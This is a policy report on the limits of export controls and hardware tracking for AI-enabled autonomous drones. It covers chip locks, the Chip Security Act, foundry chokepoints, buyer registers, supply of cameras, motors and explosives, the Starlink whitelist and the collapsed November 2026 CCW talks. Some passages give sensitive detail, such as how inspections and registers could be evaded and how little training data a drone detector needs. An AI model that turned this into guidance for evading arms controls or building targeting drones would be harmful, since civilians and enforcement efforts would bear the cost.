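The first half is more promising, because physical attacks are slow. If each module took a laboratory a day to unlock, 10,000 modules would be a serious burden even for a state. But one flaw in the software or start-up code can let an attacker unlock every module with the same design. Ansari warns that security demonstrated in data centres may not carry over to embedded devices, and cites recent work that found continuing design flaws in the protected areas of small processors. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1 that let Nintendo Switch owners run any software on their consoles. NVIDIA could not repair the consoles already sold. The original Jetson Nano uses a version of the same chip.

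Strong protection also costs proportionally more on a cheap product. If designers could add 5% to the price for a tamper-proof case and guard processor, they would have $13,500 to spend on a $270,000 server but only about $20 on a $399 Jetson kit.

Modules that people already own have no lock. A four-year changeover is plausible for data-centre chips because old ones gradually lose their value as newer ones train models faster for the same electricity. A drone maker has no such reason to upgrade, because a module that recognises trucks today will still recognise them in 2035. A lock on new modules would also raise the price of the old ones.

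### The case for concentrating on data centres

Some designers of these mechanisms don't think they need to cover small processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international system built around the guard processor, which could prove to other countries how an AI chip has been used and enforce limits on its use. An international body would oversee production and keep a registry of chip plants, relevant chips and data centres.

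The system would cover only the most powerful chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect that consumer graphics cards could be exempt. They accept that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but argue that this would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models, which they consider the most significant source of international risk.

Their checks depend on violators cheating at scale. If inspectors closely examined one device in every thousand, a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being detected. By the same formula, a batch of 100 would have a chance of less than 10%. That detection rate is acceptable when breaking the training rules takes thousands of chips. They acknowledge that other violations need far fewer chips, and that extracting a powerful model might take only one compromised device.

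The argument is sound for frontier models, but the compute that such a system can safely ignore would be enough to equip thousands of small drones. Ten thousand Orin Nano Supers have a combined TPP of about 2.6 million, equal to roughly 170 H100s, or 21 servers.

Aarne and Petrie include military AI among the possible applications and have a section on verifying "cyber-physical systems", which include machines such as drones. So a guard processor inside a weapon is conceivable, but the army that owns the weapon would have to agree to install it.

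### The bills in Congress

The main US proposal on tracking is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures.

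Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (first reported by Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach them to the defense bill. As of 5 December, none of the three measures was law.

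The most detailed public text for the defence bill is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June by Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026). It would require the Commerce Department to mandate, within a year, a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. This could be an on-site audit, a statement by a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a timed location check like the one described above. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and user.

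The amendment leaves out embedded processors. It applies to the export classes for advanced AI hardware and similar products, whereas NVIDIA lists its Jetsons under 5A992.c. It also excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", a limit repeated in a separate clause. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. The Senate bill of 2025, published on govinfo, also defined its scope by the advanced export classes.

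Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The text of the measures is much narrower than her statement, which, taken literally, would cover every exported Jetson and the chips in many household appliances.

The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether even data-centre chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in an interview that NVIDIA's staff had told him they could track the chips. The staff put nothing in writing, but NVIDIA's monitoring software makes Foster's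 account easy to believe.

Others think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the committee's version, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors came. Rehman also points out that the deadline for the first mechanisms moved from 180 days to a year, and that improved ones might not be required for about four years.

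The other two measures don't track chips. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The ban presumably wouldn't cover the Jetson Thor, which belongs to the Blackwell generation but is far weaker than the Blackwell chips used in data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. It is the only one of the three measures that could affect small processors, since the same machines can make both large and small chips.

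### Where small processors come from

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, which fit more transistors into the same area. Most of the boards in the bench tests use chips from older generations than the best data-centre chips.

| Processor | Where it is used | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepX DX-M1 | Add-on AI modules | 5 nm |
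| NVIDIA Orin | Jetson Orin family | 8 nm |
| Rockchip RK3588 | Chinese boards such as the Orange Pi 5 | 8 nm |
| Axelera Metis | Add-on AI cards | 12 nm |
| Hailo-8 | Add-on AI modules | 16 nm |
| Broadcom BCM2712 | Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 nm |
| NVIDIA Tegra X1 | Original Jetson Nano | 20 nm |
| Rockchip RK3568 | Cheaper Chinese boards | 22 nm |

Two foundries, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, make most of these chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so a government that wanted to track every Orin from the factory would have few plants to monitor. Many more plants make chips at 22 and 28 nanometres, including those of UMC in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries in the United States and elsewhere, and SMIC in China.

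The tightest chokepoint in chipmaking is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and none has gone to China. Of the processors in the table, only the 5-nanometre DX-M1 depends on EUV. Samsung's 8-nanometre process uses older deep ultraviolet machines, and Chinese foundries already have many of those.

US controls cover more than EUV machines. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. On paper, this covers the process generations used for the Orin, the Hailo-8 and the Raspberry Pi 5, but not the one used for the RK3568. The RK3568's AI unit is rated at about 1 TOPS, in theory six times what YOLO26n needs for live video.

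The controls also came after SMIC had learned to make such chips. It began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and by 2023 it was making a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's phones. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing of the machines SMIC already has. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a version under which ASML could neither sell its machines in China nor service those already there, which could cost the company as much as $9 billion in sales. Faisal reports that during negotiations lawmakers replaced the ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for US permission. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

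Without spare parts and maintenance, a foundry's output would gradually fall. That could badly reduce China's supply of data-centre chips, but drone processors would need very little of the output. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, is 300 millimetres across and holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres. If half were faulty, 10,000 working processors would take about 31 wafers. Large foundries process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so a government that gave weapons priority could find that many under almost any restriction.

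A Chinese designer may not need a Chinese foundry. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below were restricted AI chips, but it made an exception for chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors if a trusted company packaged them. That limit falls between the Orin, a robot processor with about 17 billion transistors, and the H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion.

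Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's own industry. This effect would be limited for small processors, because rivals' industries for making them are already largely developed.

### A register of buyers

The most practical measures are less ambitious than remote locks. NVIDIA could give every module a serial number that software could not change, and require its distributors to record who bought it. The module would not start until its registered buyer had activated it once, using a key that NVIDIA released only to that buyer. Anyone reselling the module would have to register the new owner.

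Much of the technology for registering and activating modules already exists. Ansari rates chip registries as near-term, and Jetson modules support secure start-up, which lets the processor run only software signed with an approved key. The buyer currently chooses that key, usually to protect a product from hackers, so the main change would be to involve NVIDIA in the first activation. Even at $5 a module, the system would add little more than 1% to the price of the cheapest kit. Each module would need to connect only once, on a workbench, and the system could not shut down a robot in use.

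Activation would mainly help investigators. When Conflict Armament Research traces a part today, the trail often ends at a wholesaler. With activation, a serial number from wreckage would lead to the last registered owner, and investigators would have reason to question a distributor whose customers' modules kept turning up in Ukraine. Activation would also make stolen and unregistered modules harder to use, which might raise the grey-market price enough to matter for the cheapest Russian drones.

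Front companies could still register, activate the modules and send them on. Deregistering a company that only meant to ship once would achieve little. Distributors could hold back large first orders or ask new customers for a deposit, but this would irritate genuine start-ups, which might well buy a different board.

The weakest point of a register is that it binds only the manufacturers that join it. Even if NVIDIA, Hailo and Raspberry Pi all took part, a Russian designer could still switch to a Rockchip board. Including Rockchip would require the cooperation of the Chinese government, which has already denounced US plans to restrict much more powerful chips.

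## Which other parts of the chain can still be controlled

A drone that finds its own target needs more than a processor. Its developers need pictures to train the software, and its manufacturer needs cameras, motors, batteries and explosive charges, usually in large numbers. Governments that can't control the small processors or the training compute may still be able to restrict some of these other inputs.

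A link in the chain is easier to control if only a few suppliers provide it, officials can tell it from civilian goods, buyers would struggle to replace it, the weapon needs it continuously, and outsiders can verify who is obeying the rule. Lamberth and Scharre apply similar criteria to treaties in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that limits on weapons are more feasible when the rule is clear, states can check on one another, and few countries have to agree. The best evidence comes from cases in which someone cut off a supply, and the war in Ukraine has produced several.

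### Battlefield imagery

Ukraine and Russia have by far the largest collections of recent combat footage. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, said in December 2024 that it had collected 2 million hours since 2022. No civilian dataset has as much footage of real tanks hidden by nets or smoke.

A developer needs very little of this footage. Fine-tuning a detector might take 10,000 pictures, which is less than three hours of video at one picture a second. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the pictures should come from many different flights. Even so, 200 hours of video would be plenty, and that is a ten-thousandth of OCHI's collection. Both armies also publish videos of their strikes, which anyone can save.

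Training a drone to recognize some targets doesn't require combat footage. Propane tanks, the reported targets in Zaporizhzhia, appear in ordinary photographs, and the drones' developers reportedly used virtual reality for training.

New footage is easier to withhold than old footage, and developers need it because crews keep adding cages, chains and netting to their vehicles. A detector trained on last year's tanks may miss this year's. In January 2026 Ukraine and the American company Palantir launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure system where approved developers can train models on combat data. Ukraine can withdraw their access, which gives it some influence over allies and companies but none over Russia, which films the same battlefield every day. No well-documented case exists of an army losing access to imagery, so it is hard to say how quickly its detectors would become less accurate.

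### Trained models and targeting software

US export rules generally don't apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to download. This exemption covers YOLOv5, the detector reportedly found in Russia's V2U drone. The one US control on model parameters covered only the most advanced closed models, and BIS removed it in November 2026. Licence terms are a weak substitute for export controls. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but in 2024 journalists found papers in which researchers linked to the Chinese army described using a Llama model to build a military chatbot.

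Software written for a weapon is easier to control. American companies need a licence to export software directly related to an item on the US munitions list, such as a missile guidance program. They do not need this licence for a program that keeps a camera pointed at a cyclist, though it may work in much the same way. The rule depends on what the developer built the software for, and it mainly restrains companies that want to keep selling to Western armies.

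In January 2020 BIS tried to define such software by its features. It required a licence, for every country except Canada, to export certain programs that train neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery. The rule covered only programs with all four listed features, including a graphical interface for marking examples, so a tool that did the same job through typed commands was exempt.

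China's new rules on drone exports go further. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026) covers software specially designed for the drones on China's control list. It also covers the technology, meaning the know-how, for controlling swarms, navigating by matching terrain and using satellite signals despite jamming.

One entry comes close to controlling autonomy itself. It covers technology that lets people and unmanned land platforms work together where communications are poor, if the technology meets all of these conditions:

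- it compresses the meaning of images by at least 75%
- it reconstructs each image within 150 milliseconds
- it correctly interprets at least 70% of task sequences on the device itself
- it responds to natural language within one second
- it completes at least 95% of its tasks in unfamiliar surroundings

This entry defines autonomy by what a system can do, without mentioning chip speed or training compute, but it would be very hard to enforce. The success rate depends on which tasks the tester chooses, and an exporter whose system scores 94% on a difficult test needs no licence under this entry. A customs officer can't measure the success rate at a port, and the software can leave the country by email.

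Suppliers have some power over software that needs frequent changes. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a RUSI paper, cites an account that users modified the firmware of drones from the Chinese company DJI 40 times in two years of war. An army that relied on a foreign company for such changes would fall behind if the company stopped supplying them. However, Russian and Ukrainian programmers made many of these changes themselves, often to remove DJI's built-in restrictions.

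### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form a picture from heat, so drones that carry them can attack at night. Western governments have restricted their export for decades, largely through lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls. The rules for common cameras with uncooled sensors depend mainly on frame rate. They are much looser below 9 frames a second, so manufacturers sell many civilian models that run just under that rate.

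Frame rate was a sensible way to separate civilian and military uses. A plumber looking for a leak can work with a low frame rate, but a drone flying at 100 km/h moves 3.1 metres between frames at 9 frames a second, compared with 0.9 metres at 30 frames a second.

The limit worked while most good sensors came from countries that enforced it. China is not a member of the group, and its companies learned to make the sensors and sold faster cameras cheaply. *Building the Arsenal*, a study of Ukraine's drone supply by the Ukrainian Snake Island Institute, cites estimates that about 90% of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are Chinese. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, because the group works by consensus.

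Tollast's prices show how much Chinese cameras lowered the cost of drones with thermal imaging. In 2022 an American Teal Golden Eagle drone with a thermal camera cost $14,800, while a DJI Mavic 3T with the same thermal resolution but lower sensitivity cost about $5,000. By late 2023 both armies were competing to buy small, disposable attack drones that could fly at night, which had been far too expensive before.

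Western rules delayed Ukraine's own purchases. The Snake Island Institute reports that US reviews of military exports typically took 40 to 45 days in 2022, and that several Western defence companies, including the thermal-camera maker Teledyne FLIR, blocked Ukrainian visitors from their websites, citing regulations.

China now has much of the power over supply that Western governments used to have. It has required export licences for infrared imaging devices since September 2023 and also restricts exports of germanium, a metal used in the lenses. The institute puts China's share of world germanium production at over 80%. American buyers who once paid $400–500 for a high-end infrared module later paid over $1,500.

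At least four Ukrainian companies now make thermal cameras, some at prices similar to Chinese ones. Two of the four rely on lenses and sensors from China. One of the most common models produces a picture of only 256 by 192 pixels, 15% as many pixels as the Teal and the Mavic 3T provide. Restrictions can therefore still reduce the quality of night attacks or make them more expensive, but they have little effect on daytime attacks.

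### Satellite-navigation receivers that resist jamming

A jammer drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites. Some receivers resist this by combining several antennas to reject signals from the jammer's direction. Western munitions and dual-use rules restrict many of these receivers, which are easier to tell apart from civilian goods than ordinary receivers are. They are becoming harder to tell apart as civilian aircraft and ships also need protection from jamming.

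Russia makes its own jam-resistant satellite-navigation antennas, called Kometa, so Western governments can at most restrict the foreign chips inside them. Ordinary receivers are too common to control. The Snake Island Institute says that one Swiss company, u-blox, has about a billion units deployed, and that Ukraine's imports came from 67 suppliers.

A camera can also replace much of what the receiver does. The V2U had only one satellite-navigation module and probably compared its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Sharma's civilian tests showed that this method can be nearly as accurate as satellite navigation. Stricter limits on jam-resistant receivers would make drones like the ordinary Geran, which flies to fixed coordinates, less effective, but would also give their makers another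 reason to add an onboard processor.

### Motors, magnets and batteries

China dominates the supply of small drone parts and has repeatedly restricted it:

- **April 2022:** DJI suspended direct sales to both Russia and Ukraine.
- **September 2023:** China began to require licences for certain drone engines, radios, lasers and infrared cameras.
- **September 2024:** It restricted a wider range of parts, including flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
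- **Late 2024:** Chinese makers of motors, batteries and flight controllers reduced or stopped shipments to the United States and Europe, as RFE/RL reported.
- **October 2025:** China was blocking NATO countries from passing drone parts on to Ukraine, according to the German outlet ntv, cited in Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route after flooding Russia* (2025).
- **August 2026:** China introduced case-by-case reviews for all listed drone goods going to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).
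- **November 2026:** The new rules on drones, parts and autonomous technology took effect.

The Snake Island Institute's report measures the effect of China's export controls on Ukraine up to mid-2025. By February 2024, some parts had tripled in price. Of 30 manufacturers surveyed, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Buying through a third country added only 1–2% to the price, according to the head of the drone maker Vyriy, but the delays were a bigger problem. Prices rose outside Ukraine too. Mezha's *Prices of Chinese drone components have doubled due to China's export controls* cites a *Financial Times* report from a Shenzhen trade fair, where industry representatives said suppliers were charging foreign buyers more than twice as much as before.

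Judging by its import figures, Ukraine found other suppliers surprisingly quickly. China's share of its drone-part imports, by value, fell from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from the EU. Some of these EU parts may well be Chinese goods resold by European companies, since Poland is a known transit country. In the survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers were still importing from China.

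China's restrictions did not stop Ukraine's drone production from growing. Ukraine imported $17.6 million of drone parts in 2023 and $135.5 million in 2024, and the number of Ukrainian drone manufacturers rose from about 87 to more than 500. Output might have grown faster without the restrictions, but an army willing to pay more can evidently keep building drones.

Russia has had an easier time buying from China. The institute reports that Chinese companies sent at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025, President Zelensky complained that Russians could buy Mavic drones while Ukrainians could not, according to RBC-Ukraine.

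Russian companies have also bought the capacity to make drone motors. The founder of Ukraine's TAF Drones was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, but Russian buyers bought the factory first. Russians also bought another Chinese company's production lines and planned to move them to Russia. The Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy could then order motors from that company with almost no wait, because the company's largest Russian customer no longer needed them. Once Russia has the production lines, China can no longer cut off Russia's supply of motors just by refusing to export them.

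The November 2026 rules are aimed mostly at larger drones. They cover a motor only if it runs on at least 48 volts, delivers at least 3 kilowatts and at least 3 kilowatts per kilogram, and has a rated speed of no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. Crop sprayers and heavy bomber drones use big, slow motors of this kind. A typical FPV drone runs on about 25 volts and its motors spin several times faster, so the motor rule doesn't cover them. The rules also cover engines above 16 kilowatts, including the Shahed's piston engine, which produces roughly 37 kilowatts.

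The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) confirms that the rules cover some of the engines Russia uses for Shaheds at its Alabuga factory. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, thanked China but said that some critical parts remained outside the controls. The rules have been in force for less than three weeks, so their effect is still unknown. China's commerce ministry has said it will approve applications that meet the requirements (Chen, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The effect will depend largely on whether officials decide that sales to Alabuga's suppliers meet them.

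A new provision requires exporters whose goods fall just short of a threshold to declare the specifications, and it lets customs officers hold a shipment while they check. This could make evasion harder for a seller who understates an engine's power, but it would do less to stop one who calls the engine something else. In 2025, Reuters found Chinese drone engines going to Russia as "cooling units".

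Magnets are often described as the hardest part to replace. Small electric motors need strong magnets made with neodymium, and according to Tollast, China produces around 90% of the world's neodymium. One expert told him that magnets from elsewhere would cost ten times as much.

Drones need only small quantities of magnets, however. If the four motors of an FPV drone contain 40 grams of magnets in total, the 4.5 million drones that Ukraine hoped to buy in 2025 would need 180 tonnes. Tollast expected Europe alone to make 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets that year, although carmakers had first claim on them. A government that gave drones priority could probably find enough. China has also treated its rare-earth controls as negotiable. After trade talks with the United States, it suspended some of them from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Bureau.

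Hobbyists can build a motor by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the problem was making 10,000 identical ones cheaply, which Chinese companies have spent 30 years learning to do.

Sanctions that China imposed in October 2024 cut off the battery supply of the American drone maker Skydio and held the company back for months, but not permanently. Skydio had won a contract from Taiwan's government and also supplies Ukraine. It had spent years moving its supply chain out of China but still bought its batteries there. After the sanctions, it had to ration customers to one battery per drone while it looked for another supplier, which it expected to take until the following spring.

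### Explosives and fuses

Explosives and military fuses are easier to distinguish from civilian goods than anything else on a drone. Most countries already license their manufacture, storage and sale. A 1991 treaty requires manufacturers to add a detectable chemical to plastic explosives. Mining and demolition companies also use explosives, but they are far fewer than the buyers of cameras or motors and already have to keep records.

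These controls can seriously hinder an armed group without a state sponsor, whether a person or software steers its drones, but they do very little against a state with an arms industry. A V2U carries up to 3 kilograms of explosives, so 100,000 of them would need up to 300 tonnes. That would fill about 43,000 of Russia's standard 152-millimetre shells, which hold about 7 kilograms each. NATO officials estimated in 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery munitions a year.

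Armies also reuse existing munitions. Tollast describes drones carrying modified grenades and warheads taken from anti-tank missiles. Shortages of artillery ammunition encouraged both sides to use more drones, because a small charge does more damage when a pilot can steer it into the target. A partial shortage of explosives could therefore increase demand for accurate drones.

### Starlink and other communications services

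Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best example of a supplier disabling equipment that an army was already using. Russian forces had obtained terminals through unauthorised resellers since at least 2024, according to The Insider. They began fitting them to drones in significant numbers around the end of 2025. The satellite link let pilots fly drones far beyond normal radio range and made Ukrainian jamming much less effective. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* describes how Shahed drones reportedly equipped with Starlink hit a civilian train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January 2026.

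SpaceX and Ukraine responded in two steps. By 31 January, terminals moving faster than 90 km/h were losing their connection. This left most vehicles unaffected but cut off fixed-wing drones, which usually fly faster. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would allow only registered terminals to work. Soldiers register theirs through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, while civilians and companies use public service centres or a government website.

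DroneXL (2026) reports that SpaceX activated the whitelist on 5 February and disconnected every unregistered terminal in Ukraine and the occupied territory. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, but that is probably the date of the speed limit.

The Starlink block had quick effects, though early accounts may exaggerate them. DroneXL wrote on the first day that Russian command had collapsed in several sectors. Three days later, bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cited a more cautious source in Ukraine's General Staff, who reported fewer attacks in some areas. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already weakening Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines.

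The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20–40% less effective, and expected Russia to need three to five years to find an adequate replacement. A fall of that size is plausible because many Russian drones used radio or fibre-optic links instead, but such a precise figure so soon after the event deserves some caution.

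SpaceX could do this because a terminal needs the company's satellites the whole time it is online. The network identifies each terminal before carrying its data, and it can estimate the terminal's position and speed. Smugglers had gotten terminals to Russian units, but the terminals became useless when SpaceX stopped serving them. NVIDIA has no comparable service to cut off, because a Jetson on a drone does all its processing on board.

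DJI's drones are an intermediate case. The company kept some control after a sale through software updates and a system that revealed where operators were. Both armies eventually got around that system by modifying the firmware, which was stored on drones they held. A Russian engineer can also change the software on a Starlink terminal, but the satellites still won't connect to it if it is unregistered.

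The whitelist still has weaknesses. Ukraine was using about 30,000 terminals, and any Ukrainian unit that failed to register in time would have lost its connection too. Someone in Ukraine could also register a terminal and pass it to Russian forces. The decision is largely up to one company, and Ukraine depends on its service as heavily as Russia did. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* reports that Russia quickly began looking for substitutes.

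Mobile phone networks offer a similar means of control, but using it disrupts civilian life more. Ukrainian investigators found a Russian V2U drone with a modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company. Ukraine in turn used Russian mobile networks for its attack on bomber bases in June 2025. A phone company can block a suspicious SIM card after identifying it, but that may be too late for a drone in flight. Russia has often shut down mobile internet across whole regions instead, which also cuts off residents.

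### Mass production

A drone that works in a test has little military effect until a factory can build thousands. Ukraine can make up to 200,000 FPV drones a month. Tollast puts the combined output of three leading American makers at about 48,000 small drones a year, which Ukraine could build in roughly a week. A country can't close such a gap quickly with money alone, because manufacturers also need trained workers, testing equipment and a steady supply of every part.

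How hard it is to restrict production depends on the type of drone. Shaheds need engines, large airframes and a substantial assembly plant. The Alabuga plant is so big that satellites can photograph it, governments can sanction its suppliers and Ukraine can attack it. FPV drone production is much harder to restrict because hundreds of small workshops can do the assembly, so a raid or an embargo on any one workshop barely affects total output.

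Standard parts cost more when they come from outside China. Tollast found flight and speed controllers that met US restrictions on Chinese parts for about $180 a set, compared with $70 for a similar Chinese set. The extra $110 matters for a drone that costs less than $500, and other non-Chinese parts raise the price further. A country cut off from China could still build drones, but it would get considerably fewer for the same money.

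For this reason, the machines that make the parts may be a better target for controls than the parts themselves. China's new rules cover the know-how for making the listed motors and engines. They don't appear to cover small FPV motors that aren't on the list, so they would probably not stop another Russian company from buying a production line for those motors.

### Autonomous and piloted drones

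Most of these measures would limit all drones, not just autonomous ones, because a piloted drone needs the same motors, battery and explosives as one that chooses its own target. A motor embargo would reduce the number of drones of every kind, but it would otherwise do little for a government whose main concern is software making decisions to kill.

A shortage of motors could even make onboard autonomy more attractive. Suppose an army has 1,000 piloted drones and 15% of them hit their targets, for 150 hits. If an embargo halves its supply of drones but onboard guidance for the last leg of the flight raises the hit rate to 75%, the remaining 500 score 375 hits. These are the optimistic hit rates reported by soldiers and manufacturers, but even a rate of 31% would beat the original 150. An army short of motors therefore has more reason to buy a processor for each drone, and its developers may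 later use the same processor for target selection.

Communications are even harder to control. Withdrawing a satellite or mobile service works only against drones that use one. V2Us from late 2025 had no modem, and the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. Russia was already removing these links, probably because of jamming, before it lost Starlink, and the loss gave it another reason to continue.

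Controls on the AT7456E would do little to stop drones that fly without a pilot. FPV drones commonly use this Chinese chip to display speed and battery level on the pilot's video, which a drone without a pilot doesn't need. The chip could be a strong chokepoint for piloted drones, because the Snake Island Institute found no Western or Japanese maker of such a specialised chip.

The training images, the trained model and the processor are the parts most specific to onboard target selection, and they are among the hardest to control. Restricting other parts is still useful. A shortage of engines would mean fewer Shaheds over Ukrainian cities, however they found their targets. Losing a satellite link hurts an army until its autonomous systems work well enough without one, which could take years for difficult targets.

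### Who can restrict what

China holds several of the strongest controls. Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues (2025) write in *The Drone Supply Chain War* that nearly every unmanned system on either side contains materials and components from Chinese factories and refineries. Russia's dependence extends beyond drones. The Moscow Times cites a Bloomberg report that Russia gets nearly 90% of its sanctioned technology from China, up from 80% a year earlier.

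China could therefore do more than any Western government to limit Russia's drone production. So far, it has used its controls more against Ukraine, the United States and their suppliers. The November rules may change this, but Western governments can only ask China to limit Russia's production, or offer it something in return.

Western governments are trying to depend less on China, which is sensible for their security but will make drones harder to control in the long run. If factories in Taiwan, Poland, Australia and the United States can all make cheap motors, an embargo by any one country will matter less. Western governments are also encouraging drone exports. In January 2026, BIS made it easier for American companies to sell certain drones to close partners (BIS 2026).

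The table applies the five tests to each link in the chain. "Continuously" refers to a finished drone in use, because factories need a steady supply of almost everything.

| Link | Few suppliers? | Distinguishable from civilian goods? | Hard to replace? | Needed continuously? | Open to verification? | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield imagery | Partly | Partly | Not for common targets | No, but models need new images | No | Ukraine and Russia, each for its own footage |
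| Trained models and targeting software | No | Only if built for a weapon | No | No, apart from updates | No | Developers, the United States, China |
| Thermal cameras | Yes | Partly, by speed and resolution | Yes, for good night vision | No | Partly | Mainly China |
| Jam-resistant navigation receivers | Partly | Mostly | Less so as camera navigation improves | No | Partly | Western states, China, Russia |
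| Motors, magnets and batteries | Yes | No | At first, and at higher cost | No | Barely | China |
| Explosives and fuses | No | Yes | For armed groups, but not for most states | No | Partly | Every state that makes them |
| Communications services | Yes | Only once users register | Yes, for long-range piloted drones | Yes, unless the drone is autonomous | Yes | SpaceX, phone companies and their governments |
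| Mass production | Few for Shaheds, many for FPVs | Partly | Yes, for large factories | No | Yes, for large factories | Producing states, and China through parts and machinery |

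## Rules on use and the record of arms control

A rule on use applies to the people who launch a weapon, so it can cover a drone with a $50 processor as easily as one with a far more powerful computer. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, already forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. For more than a decade, governments have argued in Geneva about whether weapons that select their own targets need further rules.

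### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and most states there wanted to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

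The attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*. The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the decision with the main proposals:

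| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **Adopted decision** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

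Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened overnight. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", although the promise of a treaty was already gone. Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

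Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names only Russia. The conference's final document does not identify who objected, and the meetings were closed, so these accounts depend on what delegates told reporters. They fit the public record, though. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

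The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, under which the experts only had to collect possible elements of an instrument. They now have to write the instrument and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. But the recommendation also requires consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block it in 2028. The experts next meet on 1–5 March 2027.

### What the experts have agreed

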